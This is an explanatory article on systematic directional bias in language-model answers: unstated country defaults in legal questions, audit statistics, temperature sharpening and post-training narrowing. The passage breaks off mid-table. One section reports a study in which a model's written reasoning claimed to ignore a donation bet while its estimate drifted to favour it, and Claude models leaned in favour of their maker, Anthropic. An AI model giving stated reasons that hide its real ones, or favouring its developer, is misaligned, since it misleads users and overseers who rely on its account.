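# Systematic directional bias in language-model answers, and why no single response shows it

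## What a directional error is, and why one answer cannot show it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Post-training, a later round of learning from examples and feedback, turns this predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. The model's training distribution is the mix of languages, places, topics and viewpoints in the material from both stages. This mix does not match the world's population. English text from the United States, for example, makes up far more than its share. Systematic directional bias is the tendency of a model's answers to err repeatedly in the same direction, often towards whatever is most common in its training distribution. A reader may find nothing odd in any one answer, because the pattern appears only across many answers.

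Such a pattern can appear even when no answer is wrong. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please." in 200 independent queries, and it returned Japan 168 times. When they reordered the words to "Please name a country.", the most common answer was Canada, with 104 of 200. They ran both versions at a low temperature, a setting that makes word choice less random. The older GPT-4.1 returned Brazil in 190 of 200 cases, whereas GPT-5, like GPT-5.1, mostly returned Japan, and returned Brazil only 4 times.

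A request to name a country has no right or wrong answer, as Janowicz and colleagues point out, so a person who asks a model once and reads "Japan" has no ground for complaint. But an even draw from the world's 195 or so countries would produce Japan only about once in 200 tries. A model that names Japan much more often than that shows skew, which is a lopsided spread of answers over many repetitions of a request, whether or not any of them is wrong. Skew alone is not error, but it can still matter. Someone who asks several friends where to go on holiday expects to hear several places, whereas the users of one model may all hear the same few without knowing it.

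### From skew to error

A skew produces errors when a question's right answer depends on a fact the user has not given. A model that answers such an underspecified question has to assume that fact, and what it assumes is its default.

Underspecified questions are common, though how common depends on the definition. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models and had GPT-4o sort them. About 18% lacked information essential to any answer, such as which league is meant in "What is the best team in the league?" On a looser criterion, three models all classified a little over half of the queries as needing more context. These figures are rough, because language models did the sorting and the queries came from test sets. The looser criterion also includes open-ended requests, such as one for a summary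 of recent work on mRNA, where the missing context doesn't make any particular answer false.

Law gives cleaner cases, because the missing fact is usually the country. Most countries follow one of two legal traditions. Civil-law judges, as in Germany and France, start from a written code. Common-law judges, as in England and the United States, more often start from precedent, meaning earlier court decisions. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, places most of Europe, Central and South America, the Middle East and Asia in the civil-law group, and the United Kingdom and its former colonies in the common-law group. The groups overlap. South Africa and Quebec mix the two traditions, Brazil has begun to give weight to precedent, and most common-law countries also have codes.

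The answer to "Can my mother cut me out of her will?" depends on the country. In England, a parent may leave property more or less freely, and a court steps in only where a family member would otherwise go without appropriate support (Kroppenberg, 2012, *Compulsory Portion*). In Germany, a disinherited child can claim half of what she would have inherited without the will, whether or not she needs the money. In an example from the European e-Justice Portal's *Succession* factsheet on Germany, a woman leaves her whole estate of EUR 100,000 to her husband. Their daughter would have inherited half without the will, so she can demand EUR 25,000 from him in cash.

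Suppose a model assumes English law by default, and the person asking is this German daughter, who earns her own living. The model answers that she is entitled to nothing, which is EUR 25,000 too low. The same assumption also makes the answer too low for a disinherited child in Austria, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy or Portugal, since on Kroppenberg's account all of these countries secure a share for close family regardless of need. Each of these answers understates the child's claim. This is a directional error, meaning that the average error, measured against a stated reference, stays away from zero in one direction as answers accumulate.

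The reference is the standard we compare the answers with. Here it is the law that applies to the person asking; for other questions it may be a survey of people or a verified fact. A report has to state it because the size of the error depends on it. If everyone who asks lives in England, the model with the English default makes no error. If half of them are in the German daughter's position, the average error is minus EUR 12,500. A model could also be wrong every time without being directionally biased. If it applied English law to the Germans and German law to the English, in equal numbers and for equal estates, the shortfalls and excesses would cancel and the average error would be zero.

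### Bias, noise and the number of answers

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long distinguished systematic error from random error. The international vocabulary of the JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's standard guides, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". It is defined relative to a reference value, which may be a true value, a very accurate standard or a value fixed by convention. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and its average over many repetitions is generally taken as zero. The equivalent for language models is noise, the variation between answers that cancels out when one averages many of them.

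Some algebra shows how the two behave. Let a model give n independent answers to questions of one kind. Write b for the long-run average error (the bias) and σ for the standard deviation of the individual errors around b (the spread). The mean squared error of the average of the n answers is then

b² + σ²/n

Each error is b plus a random part with mean zero and variance σ². Averaging n answers leaves b unchanged but reduces the variance of the random part to σ²/n, because the random parts are independent. The expected squared error of the average is therefore b² + σ²/n, with no cross term because the random part has mean zero. For a single answer, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, which is the equation the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave his interviewer, Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*.

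Take an invented model whose estimates run 5 points too high on average, with a spread of 20.

| Answers averaged (n) | Part due to bias (b²) | Part due to noise (σ²/n) | Mean squared error | Standard error (σ/√n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 425 | 20 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 64 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 1 |

In a single answer, the bias is small compared with the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 40% of this model's answers will be too low, even though its answers are too high on average. It takes 64 answers for the bias to reach twice the standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. An audit of 64 answers would clear that threshold only about half the time, and it would need about 125 answers to clear it four times in five. Beyond that, averaging more answers improves accuracy very little, because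 the mean squared error approaches 25 but never goes below it.

Often an error has a direction but no natural size, as when an answer applies the law of the wrong country. Odds are more useful in such cases. For example, a biased model might make 80% of its errors in one direction, while an unbiased model's errors split evenly. One error in the suspected direction then favours bias by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, so anyone who thought bias unlikely beforehand should still think so. One error in the other direction counts 2.5 to 1 against bias. Twenty independent errors can provide much stronger evidence because these factors multiply. If 16 of the 20 go the suspected way, the result is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1 in favour of bias. If they split 10 and 10, the result is about 87 to 1 against it.

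Repeating a question isn't enough to reveal bias either. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates this with teams shooting at targets. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, Team B's cluster just as tightly off to one side, and other teams' shots scatter widely. From the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scattered teams still stand out, but nobody can tell Team A from Team B. Similarly, measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, while measuring noise does not. A user who asks the same question five times and gets five matching answers has evidence of little noise, but can't tell from the agreement whether the answers are biased. GPT-4.1, which answered "Brazil" 190 times, is extremely consistent by this measure.

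### Why the person asking does not notice

Four separate obstacles stand between a directional error and the person who receives it. Clearing one of them leaves the rest in place.

An answer can be accurate but describe the wrong country. A reader in Munich who is given an accurate account of English inheritance law will find that the rules and courts it describes are real. Checking them therefore tends to reassure her, whereas checking a made-up fact tends to expose it. Wang and Suresh (2026) stress in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that the text can be fluent and coherent while resting on a legal and administrative setting that the user never had in mind.

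Another obstacle is that the user has no other answer to compare. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, describe the same problem in judging discrimination among people. Their example is someone who sees a civil servant treat an immigrant in an unfriendly way but doesn't know how the official treats others, and he may be unfriendly to everyone. A chatbot user likewise sees one reply, and not what the model would have written if the question had named Germany, been worded differently or been asked in another language. There is seldom any hint in the reply that another answer was possible. *LUCid*, a benchmark for assistants that adapt to their users over time, included a test in which models had no information about the user and received questions whose answers depend on location. According to *LUCid* (2026), most responses assumed a US or other Western setting,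 and the models did this consistently instead of pointing out the ambiguity or asking where the user was.

Users also often lack a reference answer to check the model's answer against. People mostly ask about inheritance law because they do not know it, so they are poorly placed to spot an error. Experiments by Jakob and colleagues show how much information people need to judge bias. Participants had to flag suspicious decisions about pay raises. The experimenters first had to teach them the rule that determined who deserved a raise, and then give them a large number of cases, some fair and some not. Users of a language model ordinarily have neither the rule nor the cases. For some questions, such as the chance of a stock-market crash in the next five years, nobody has a reference answer yet.

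Finally, even an error the user catches gives them very little information about the next answer (the 1.6 to 1 in the odds example). A single bullet hole to the left of the bull's-eye could come from a team with a bent gunsight or from a team of poor shots, and the best prediction for the next shot is different in each case. The user who catches a mistake will probably correct it and move on, which is reasonable but leaves the pattern unchanged.

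### What an expert can see in one answer

Someone who already knows the correct rules can still recognise from a single answer that it applies the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh cite a report by the outlet CanadianSME from the 2026 tax season about accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite Yerty's guide to UK employment disputes, which warns of chatbots that import foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines.

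They could not tell from one answer whether the error was systematic. An accountant who has corrected fifty such answers is better placed to tell, but she does not see a random sample. Clients bring her the chatbot answers that worried them or got them into trouble, and she does not know how many good answers they never showed her.

Kahneman told Nesterak that one can recognise bias in a single decision but cannot identify noise in any particular judgement, which seems to contradict the argument so far. His example was an employer who turns a woman down because she is a woman. Recognising the bias there requires knowing the employer's reason as well as the decision. Kahneman was open about using "bias" in two senses, for an average error and for a psychological mechanism inside one person. A single case can be enough to show the mechanism, provided it is visible, but cannot show an average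 error.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it possible to test how often the mechanism shows. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The prompt included a note that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. A matched version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without any note, so if a model ignored the bet, its estimates should fall on the side that benefits the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

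Which of the answers were biased? Betley and colleagues treat the estimates as a mixture. Some come out just as they would have without the note, and the rest go to the good side because of it. If p₀ is the share on the good side without the note and p₁ the share with it, the fraction of biased answers is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

With p₀ at 0.5 and p₁ at 0.9, this gives 0.8. Out of 100 answers, 90 land on the good side, 80 because of the note and 10 that would have landed there anyway. We can't tell from an answer of "36 million" which group it belongs to, so we can know that most of the answers are biased without being able to identify any biased answer with certainty.

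The written reasoning helped reveal the bias in some models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote in one transcript that it should aim above the threshold to support the good cause. Kahneman's condition holds there, so a reader can identify the bias from that single case. The Claude models mostly did the opposite. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would ignore the bet, then revised its estimate step by step from 54 million to 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million, while describing the figures along the way as honest. A suspicious reader might notice this, but it took the matched prompts to show that the stated reason was not the real one. A model may well write nothing about an unstated default such as "the user lives in the United States", because it has filled that gap before it starts reasoning about the law.

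### Two ways to build an audit

A single answer cannot show the lean, so researchers ask a model many controlled questions and analyse the answers together. Such a study is called an audit. Most audits either change one cue in otherwise matched questions or leave a cue out and see what the model supplies in its place.

Like the giraffe experiment, another test by Betley and colleagues changes a cue, but it is closer to ordinary use. A user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The researchers varied only the company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own maker, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, apply the same idea to the wording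 of unfinished sentences. Their tool, TreeTracer, starts from a line such as "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with a list of men's names, and merges hundreds of continuations into one branching diagram, so that an analyst can compare their probabilities. They reason that any one output is only one of many possible paths, and that an association may appear only in paths the model rarely takes.

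Matched questions are useful because they don't require a reference answer. Nobody knows whether there is an AI bubble or when it will burst, but the answer should not depend on who is asking or which shares they ask about. However, the comparison shows only that the answers differ, not which is nearer the truth. It also depends on the cue being irrelevant, and Betley and colleagues concede that a model might reasonably take the investor to be asking about the named company's prospects. They therefore added a test in which the company appears only as a tag at the end of a tweet, and the Claude Opus models they tested still leaned towards Anthropic. For the study of defaults, the most serious limitation is that the comparison cannot detect an error common to both versions. For example, if a model applies English law to every question about wills, changing the asker's name will not reveal the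 error.

Wang and Suresh tested which country's rules a model assumes when the prompt gives no cue. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters such as legal protection against discrimination, leaving out every country name, statute, agency and local term. An annotator then recorded which country's rules, if any, each answer described. Wang and Suresh also ran part of the audit as a forced choice, telling the model to pick one option without hedging or declining, which reveals a default that a list of several countries might otherwise hide. Such an audit measures skew, and identifying error also requires knowing or assuming who is asking. An answer about US unemployment insurance is correct for a user in Ohio but wrong for a user in Hamburg who sends the same prompt. They therefore describe a risk to users, and they do not present their prompts as a representative sample of what people ask.

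Wang and Suresh combined the two designs by withholding the country and putting every prompt in both English and Chinese.

### Repeated answers to one question

An audit can produce thousands of answers, but their number can serve as n in the standard-error formula only if the answers are independent with respect to the claim being made. If one treats the 200 queries of Janowicz and colleagues as separate observations, Japan's share is 84%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. That is a good estimate for the exact words "Name a country, please." It is worthless as an estimate for requests to name a country in general, because moving one word reduced Japan's share to 48% at most. Another thousand repetitions of the first wording would have narrowed the error bar without revealing this effect.

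Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose an audit puts N questions to a model and collects K answers to each. The variance of the overall average has two parts:

(variance between questions) / N + (variance between answers to the same question) / (K × N)

Repeating questions raises K, which shrinks only the second part of the variance. Only adding new questions shrinks the first part. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Pooling all K × N answers as if they were independent gives a standard error that is wrong, usually far too small.

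The same problem arises when different questions resemble one another. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has many questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this on real data, the standard error was about three times the naive figure. It was nearly twice the naive figure for MGSM, which has each of its mathematics questions in ten languages. The MGSM result matters to anyone who audits a model in several languages, because ten translations of one question give less information than ten unrelated questions.

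Survey statisticians account for correlated answers with the design effect, which goes back to Leslie Kish. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values in model answers, gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Dividing the raw count by this factor gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. Wang and Suresh had 2,520 answers to 60 prompts, or 42 per prompt. If the correlation were 0.5 (an invented value), the design effect would be 21.5, and the 2,520 answers would be equivalent to about 117 independent ones. If the answers to each prompt were all alike, they would be equivalent to 60.

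Wang and Suresh allowed for dependence among their answers by recomputing their results thousands of times on random redraws of whole prompts and whole models. They also counted in how many of their seven models the pattern held. Counting by model avoids overstating the sample size, but it leaves a sample of only seven. With so few groups, the standard corrections for dependence become unreliable. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, and reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 8% to 12% of the time. Seven fair coins all come up heads only once in 128 tosses, so seven models leaning the same way is strong evidence if the models are as independent as the coins. However, models that learned from much the same text may err on the same questions and in the same direction. The degree to which two models do so is their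 error correlation, and the higher it is, the less a seventh model adds to the evidence from the first six.

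## How skewed text becomes a near-constant answer

Different models learn from much the same text because most of it comes from the public web. Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and filter out duplicates and junk. FineWeb, a free collection built this way, gives an idea of how much of the text is English. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in training data, FineWeb's English part holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A companion collection for other languages, FineWeb-2, holds over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. At the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words, the English part has about 11 trillion words, between three and four times as many as the other languages combined.

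### From the web to the training mix

The other languages are unevenly represented too. Russian makes up 13.3% of FineWeb-2's documents, Mandarin 12.7% and German 9.4%, according to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland. Standard Arabic has 1.3%, less than half the share of Polish. Dutch, with some 25 million native speakers, has more documents than Indonesian, the national language of about 280 million people. The order changes slightly when measured by words instead of documents. *FineWeb2* (2025), which introduced the collection, lists 331 billion words of Japanese and 262 billion each of German and Spanish.

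The weight of English in a model's training data depends on developers' decisions as well as on the web, because developers select and reweight text before training. The Apertus team kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in each of twenty languages with plentiful data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model, whose developers took only five languages from FineWeb-2 (German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), which account for about a third of that dataset's documents. Meta also adjusted its mix by subject. Its engineers trained small models on various mixes to predict how a large one would perform, and they cut back subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a final mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, out of 15.6 trillion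 tokens. For the first Llama 3 release, three months earlier, Meta had put the non-English share at a little over 5%, spread over more than 30 languages.

A web page's country is harder to identify than its language, since a page in English may come from Lagos, Delhi or Ohio. Any figure for the American share of a corpus is therefore an estimate. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) located the servers behind 100,000 random pages from each of five mainly English corpora. Most were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. But a Kenyan newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, so this method could easily overstate the American share. *AboutMe* (2024) found that web address endings such as .uk identify the country of only about 10% of sites, while software that picks out place names on the sites' "About" pages could assign a country to 63%.

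### Completing a sentence about income tax

During training, a model adjusts its probabilities so that the words which really came next in the corpus become more likely. Take the unfinished sentence "You must file your income tax return by". In an American text the next words are probably "April 15", and in a British one "31 January". If nothing earlier in the text gives away the country, a well-trained model will split its probability according to how often each kind of text contains such a sentence. Writing c for the country,

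P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(next word | prompt, c)

where the sum runs over all countries. A prompt that names Britain pushes P(Britain | prompt) towards 1, and the other terms vanish. Without a country in the prompt, the first factor depends on the mix of texts in the corpus.

Suppose that 60% of the texts containing the sentence are American and the rest are British. The model then gives the American deadline a probability of 60% and the British one 40%. Its answer will follow one country's rules rather than blend the two, because the model writes one token at a time and everything it has written so far becomes part of the prompt for the next token. Once it has written "April", P(United States | prompt) is close to 1, and the sentences that follow will probably be about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and federal tax brackets, which keeps the answer coherent even when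 the country is wrong.

The model can also give a general answer. Wang and Suresh used income tax as the example in their instructions to annotators. An answer that names the IRS and the federal brackets counts as American, while the answer that most countries tax income progressively counts as generic.

The income-tax account is an inference from how training works, and the 60/40 split is invented. To test the account, one would have to count the contexts in which the phrase appears in a particular corpus and compare them with the answers of a model trained on that corpus. *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) also assumes that models supply missing context from the distributions they have learned. It measures which kinds of city ten models treat as typical, but not how they came to do so.

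### What temperature does to a small lead

At each step the model produces a list of probabilities, and a program picks one token from the list. The temperature T governs how it picks. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and below 1 the odds of a more likely option over a less likely one increase. A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.3 the odds become 1.5 to the power 3.33, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a split of 79/21. At T = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a split of 98/2.

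| Temperature | Starting from 55/45 | Starting from 60/40 | Starting from 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53/47 | 55/45 | 67/33 |
| 1 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 80/20 |
| 0.7 | 57/43 | 64/36 | 88/12 |
| 0.3 | 66/34 | 79/21 | 99/1 |
| 0.1 | 88/12 | 98/2 | over 99.9% for the leader |

Someone who asked this model the tax question 200 times at T = 0.1 would see the British deadline three or four times. The model would seem to have a fixed belief that its users are American, even though the texts behind the answer were close to evenly divided. Wang and Suresh ran their audit at T = 0.1, a setting that reveals which country leads for each prompt but very little about how narrow the lead is.

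The rule also works backwards. When Janowicz and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to name a country at a temperature of 0.3, it answered only Japan or Canada. Japan led 168 to 32, and those odds of 5.25 to 1 correspond to about 1.6 to 1 at T = 1, or a 62/38 split. When the word "please" was moved, Canada led 104 to 96, which corresponds to 51/49. The move may therefore have lowered the model's own probability for Japan only from 62% to 49%, and the low temperature amplified the shift. This calculation treats the country as a single choice and ignores sampling error, but it suggests that the model is less erratic than the raw counts make it look.

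*Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of 10 models on 297 categories of place, in which answers became more diverse, but possibly less accurate, as temperature rose. One measure of diversity it describes is the effective number of places, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals 2 when two places come up equally often and 1 when the answer never varies. The 60/40 split has 1.96 effective places at T = 1 and only 1.09 at T = 0.1.

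Janowicz and colleagues propose using temperature as a measuring instrument. Their default strength, for a concept C whose default answer is c*, is

ds(C) ∝ min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some i ≠ c*}

In words, one raises the temperature until some answer other than the default turns up with a frequency above δ, a cut-off chosen in advance. Asked for a zoo, models mostly return the San Diego Zoo. As the temperature rises, Schönbrunn in Vienna and Prospect Park in Brooklyn begin to appear, and the higher the temperature this takes, the stronger the default. With only two possible answers, the temperature rule gives the breaking point directly. If the default has probability p at T = 1, it breaks at

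T = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln((1 − δ) / δ)

With δ at 5%, a 60/40 default breaks at a temperature of 0.14, a 90/10 default at 0.75 and a 99/1 default at 1.56. All three would look almost constant at T = 0.1. The measure needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities are private, as long as the tester can change the temperature. It is still a proposal, and its results can be compared across models only if everyone uses the same δ.

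### Post-training narrows the choice

Finished assistants often lack the variety of the corpus even at a temperature of 1, so temperature can't be the only cause. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o at T = 1 for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. When they asked for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, all 200 replies were A. On some of their tasks, the top answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Reducing that ratio to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

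To find out where this comes from, Jang and colleagues compared finished models with their base models, the same models before post-training. They asked each model to sample from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the sample to match its target. From base to finished model, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate version, got worse at each stage. Its distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

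Two further tests make this good evidence that instruction tuning narrows the answers. A coding version of Qwen2.5, trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code but not instruction-tuned, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than its base, so more training does not by itself narrow the answers. Jang and colleagues also took the change that instruction tuning had made to Qwen's weights and added it to the base model in varying amounts. The distance rose with the amount added, reaching 0.459 with the full change and 0.519 with 125% of it. The base models were not good samplers either, and all of them failed on the two targets with five uneven options, so post-training strengthened a tendency they already had.

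In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that answers become near-constant because the people who rate them for preference training tend to like familiar text. They studied 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On average, raters found an answer more helpful when a base model gave its wording a higher probability.

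*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what this does to a model. Let the reward for an answer be its true usefulness u plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_base^γ × exp(u/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

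Among equally useful answers, the second factor is the same and cancels, which leaves p_base^γ. This is the temperature rule with 1/γ in place of T. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, so γ is above 1, but how far above depends on β, which developers choose. If γ is 3, a 60/40 split in the base model becomes 77/23 at T = 1. Sampling at T = 0.3 raises the exponent from 3 to 10, which makes the split 98/2.

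The raters' taste is real, but it can't be the only cause. Mistral's developers describe their model as tuned on examples, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that the theory is about, yet its answers still narrowed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages. The "Think" line lost 62% of its base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The "Instruct" line lost 38% at that stage and collapsed only at the preference stage. The Think line's example answers came from just two other models, which is consistent with its early loss. Experiments show the narrowing, but its cause seems to vary with how the model is trained.

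### Which way post-training pushes

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined who gains from the narrowing, using small Llama 2 and Mistral models that are now several generations old. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Before post-training, they did about equally badly on all three, with Mistral at around 8%. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral on one dataset added 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. In the worst case, a gap of about 1 point grew to 17. The models' answers to opinion surveys also moved closer to those of Americans relative to those of Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians.

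The examples used for tuning can be even more heavily English than the corpus. UltraChat, one of the sets behind these models, was 99.9% English. The developers of another model, Tülu, meant to build an English assistant, but their tuning set was only 87% English. The other 13% seems to have helped, as Tülu's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested.

A slanted training signal doesn't always reach the finished model, however. Ryan and colleagues examined Starling's reward model, the program that scored its answers during training. They had the reward model score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched the views of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Starling itself did not adopt this ranking, but ordered countries much as the other Mistral-based models did, including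 the base model. Ryan and colleagues infer that when the tuning questions don't cover a subject, preferences from the original corpus survive. If few of the tuning examples are about tax, the same could hold for the country a model assumes in a tax question. But Ryan and colleagues studied models that others had released, so they could not change one ingredient at a time.

Political content allows a more direct comparison between text and answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from the training sets of three open model families by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the original corpora, about 6.3 in the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 3 and about 4.5 in its preference data. The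 tuning sets contained less political text than the original corpora (2.5% of documents against 5.4%). When tested on news, the classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. These figures describe only a skew, since there is no agreed correct proportion.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy positions, such as support for a larger welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. In OLMo 3 the correlation was already above 0.9 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, so the lean was largely in place before post-training began. These correlations are what one would expect if models absorb the balance of their training text, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is calculated from only eight points. The corpora also correlate with one another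 at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result does not establish that changing the data would change the answers.

### Where frequency falls short

Language models seldom name the United States when asked to name a country, although that is the answer we would expect if they simply repeated what their training data mentions most. In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Japan when asked to describe people in a specific country, and ChatGPT-4o favoured Canada when asked to name one. Janowicz and colleagues argue that the frequency of countries in the training data doesn't readily explain why GPT-4.1 favours Brazil and GPT-5 favours Japan, or why moving one word in the request has such an effect.

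A more specific version of the frequency account, based on how often each country follows this kind of request, is plausible, since Americans who want an example of "a country" may well pick a foreign one. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's default changed from one model to the next, unless the relevant text changed too. Other results also fit the frequency account badly. In *Stochastic Streets* (2026), models asked for random addresses in four European cities kept returning to a few streets, and some of the most famous streets never came up. A few models even repeated particular house numbers with no obvious significance. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) likewise found that the places dominating the output of six models did not match their real-world prominence. Neither result refutes the frequency account, though, because prominence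 in the world is only a rough guide to frequency in a corpus.

The arithmetic of sharpening may reconcile these findings. With the combined exponent of 10 from the earlier example, a 55/45 lead for Japan over Brazil becomes 88/12, and a 45/55 deficit becomes 12/88. A small change in the corpus, tuning or wording that reverses a narrow lead can therefore replace one near-constant answer with another. But if an 80/20 lead shrinks to 70/30, the leading option still gets more than 99.9% of the answers. If this reasoning is right, defaults should be fragile where many options are about equally common, as with countries named at random, and stable where one option is far ahead, as US rules may be in English text about income tax. This is an inference, which could be tested directly by training otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their share of American text, then asking each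 model when tax returns are due.

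## Questions about law and public services that name no country

Wang and Suresh audited which country's rules a chatbot assumes when the user names none. Their 60 prompts cover income tax, employment, health care, schooling, pensions, housing, data protection and the courts. They wrote the list by hand and checked its coverage against legal-help datasets and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each prompt is a short phrase, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher wrote every prompt in English and Chinese and checked that the two versions meant the same thing.

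Four of the seven models come from US companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Wang and Suresh ran every prompt under three conditions, which differ in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. In the first, they used no system prompt. In the second, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant and should answer directly and concisely. In the third, the forced choice, they asked for only the model's "single best response". None of the instructions mentions a country. With one answer per combination, 60 prompts, two languages, seven models and three conditions make 2,520 answers.

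### How the answers got their labels

One bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and gave each answer one of six labels. "US", "China" and "Other" are for answers that rely on the rules of a single place, even if they only identify it indirectly, for example by mentioning HMRC, the British tax authority. "Multiple" is for answers that describe two or more countries without settling on one, and "Generic" is for answers that keep to general principles. "None" is for refusals and answers that miss the topic. Wang and Suresh used a human annotator because a language model judging the answers might share the defaults they were trying to measure.

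A second coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 of them, or 83.3%. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so Wang and Suresh also report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both coders handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa was 0.78, which implies a chance agreement of about 24%. It fell to 0.72 when they merged the labels into two groups, answers that rely on one country and answers that don't. About half of all answers belong to each group, so a kappa of 0.72 means roughly 21 disagreements in 150. Most of the 25 disagreements were therefore about whether an answer had committed itself to a country at all, and very few can have been about which country it was. The labels are better evidence of which way the answers lean than of how often they lean.

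### Most English answers did not pick a country until told to

Wang and Suresh report their main results separately for US-built and Chinese-built models. Pooling all seven models gives these percentages, with 420 answers in each row:

| Language and condition | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several countries | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no system prompt | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
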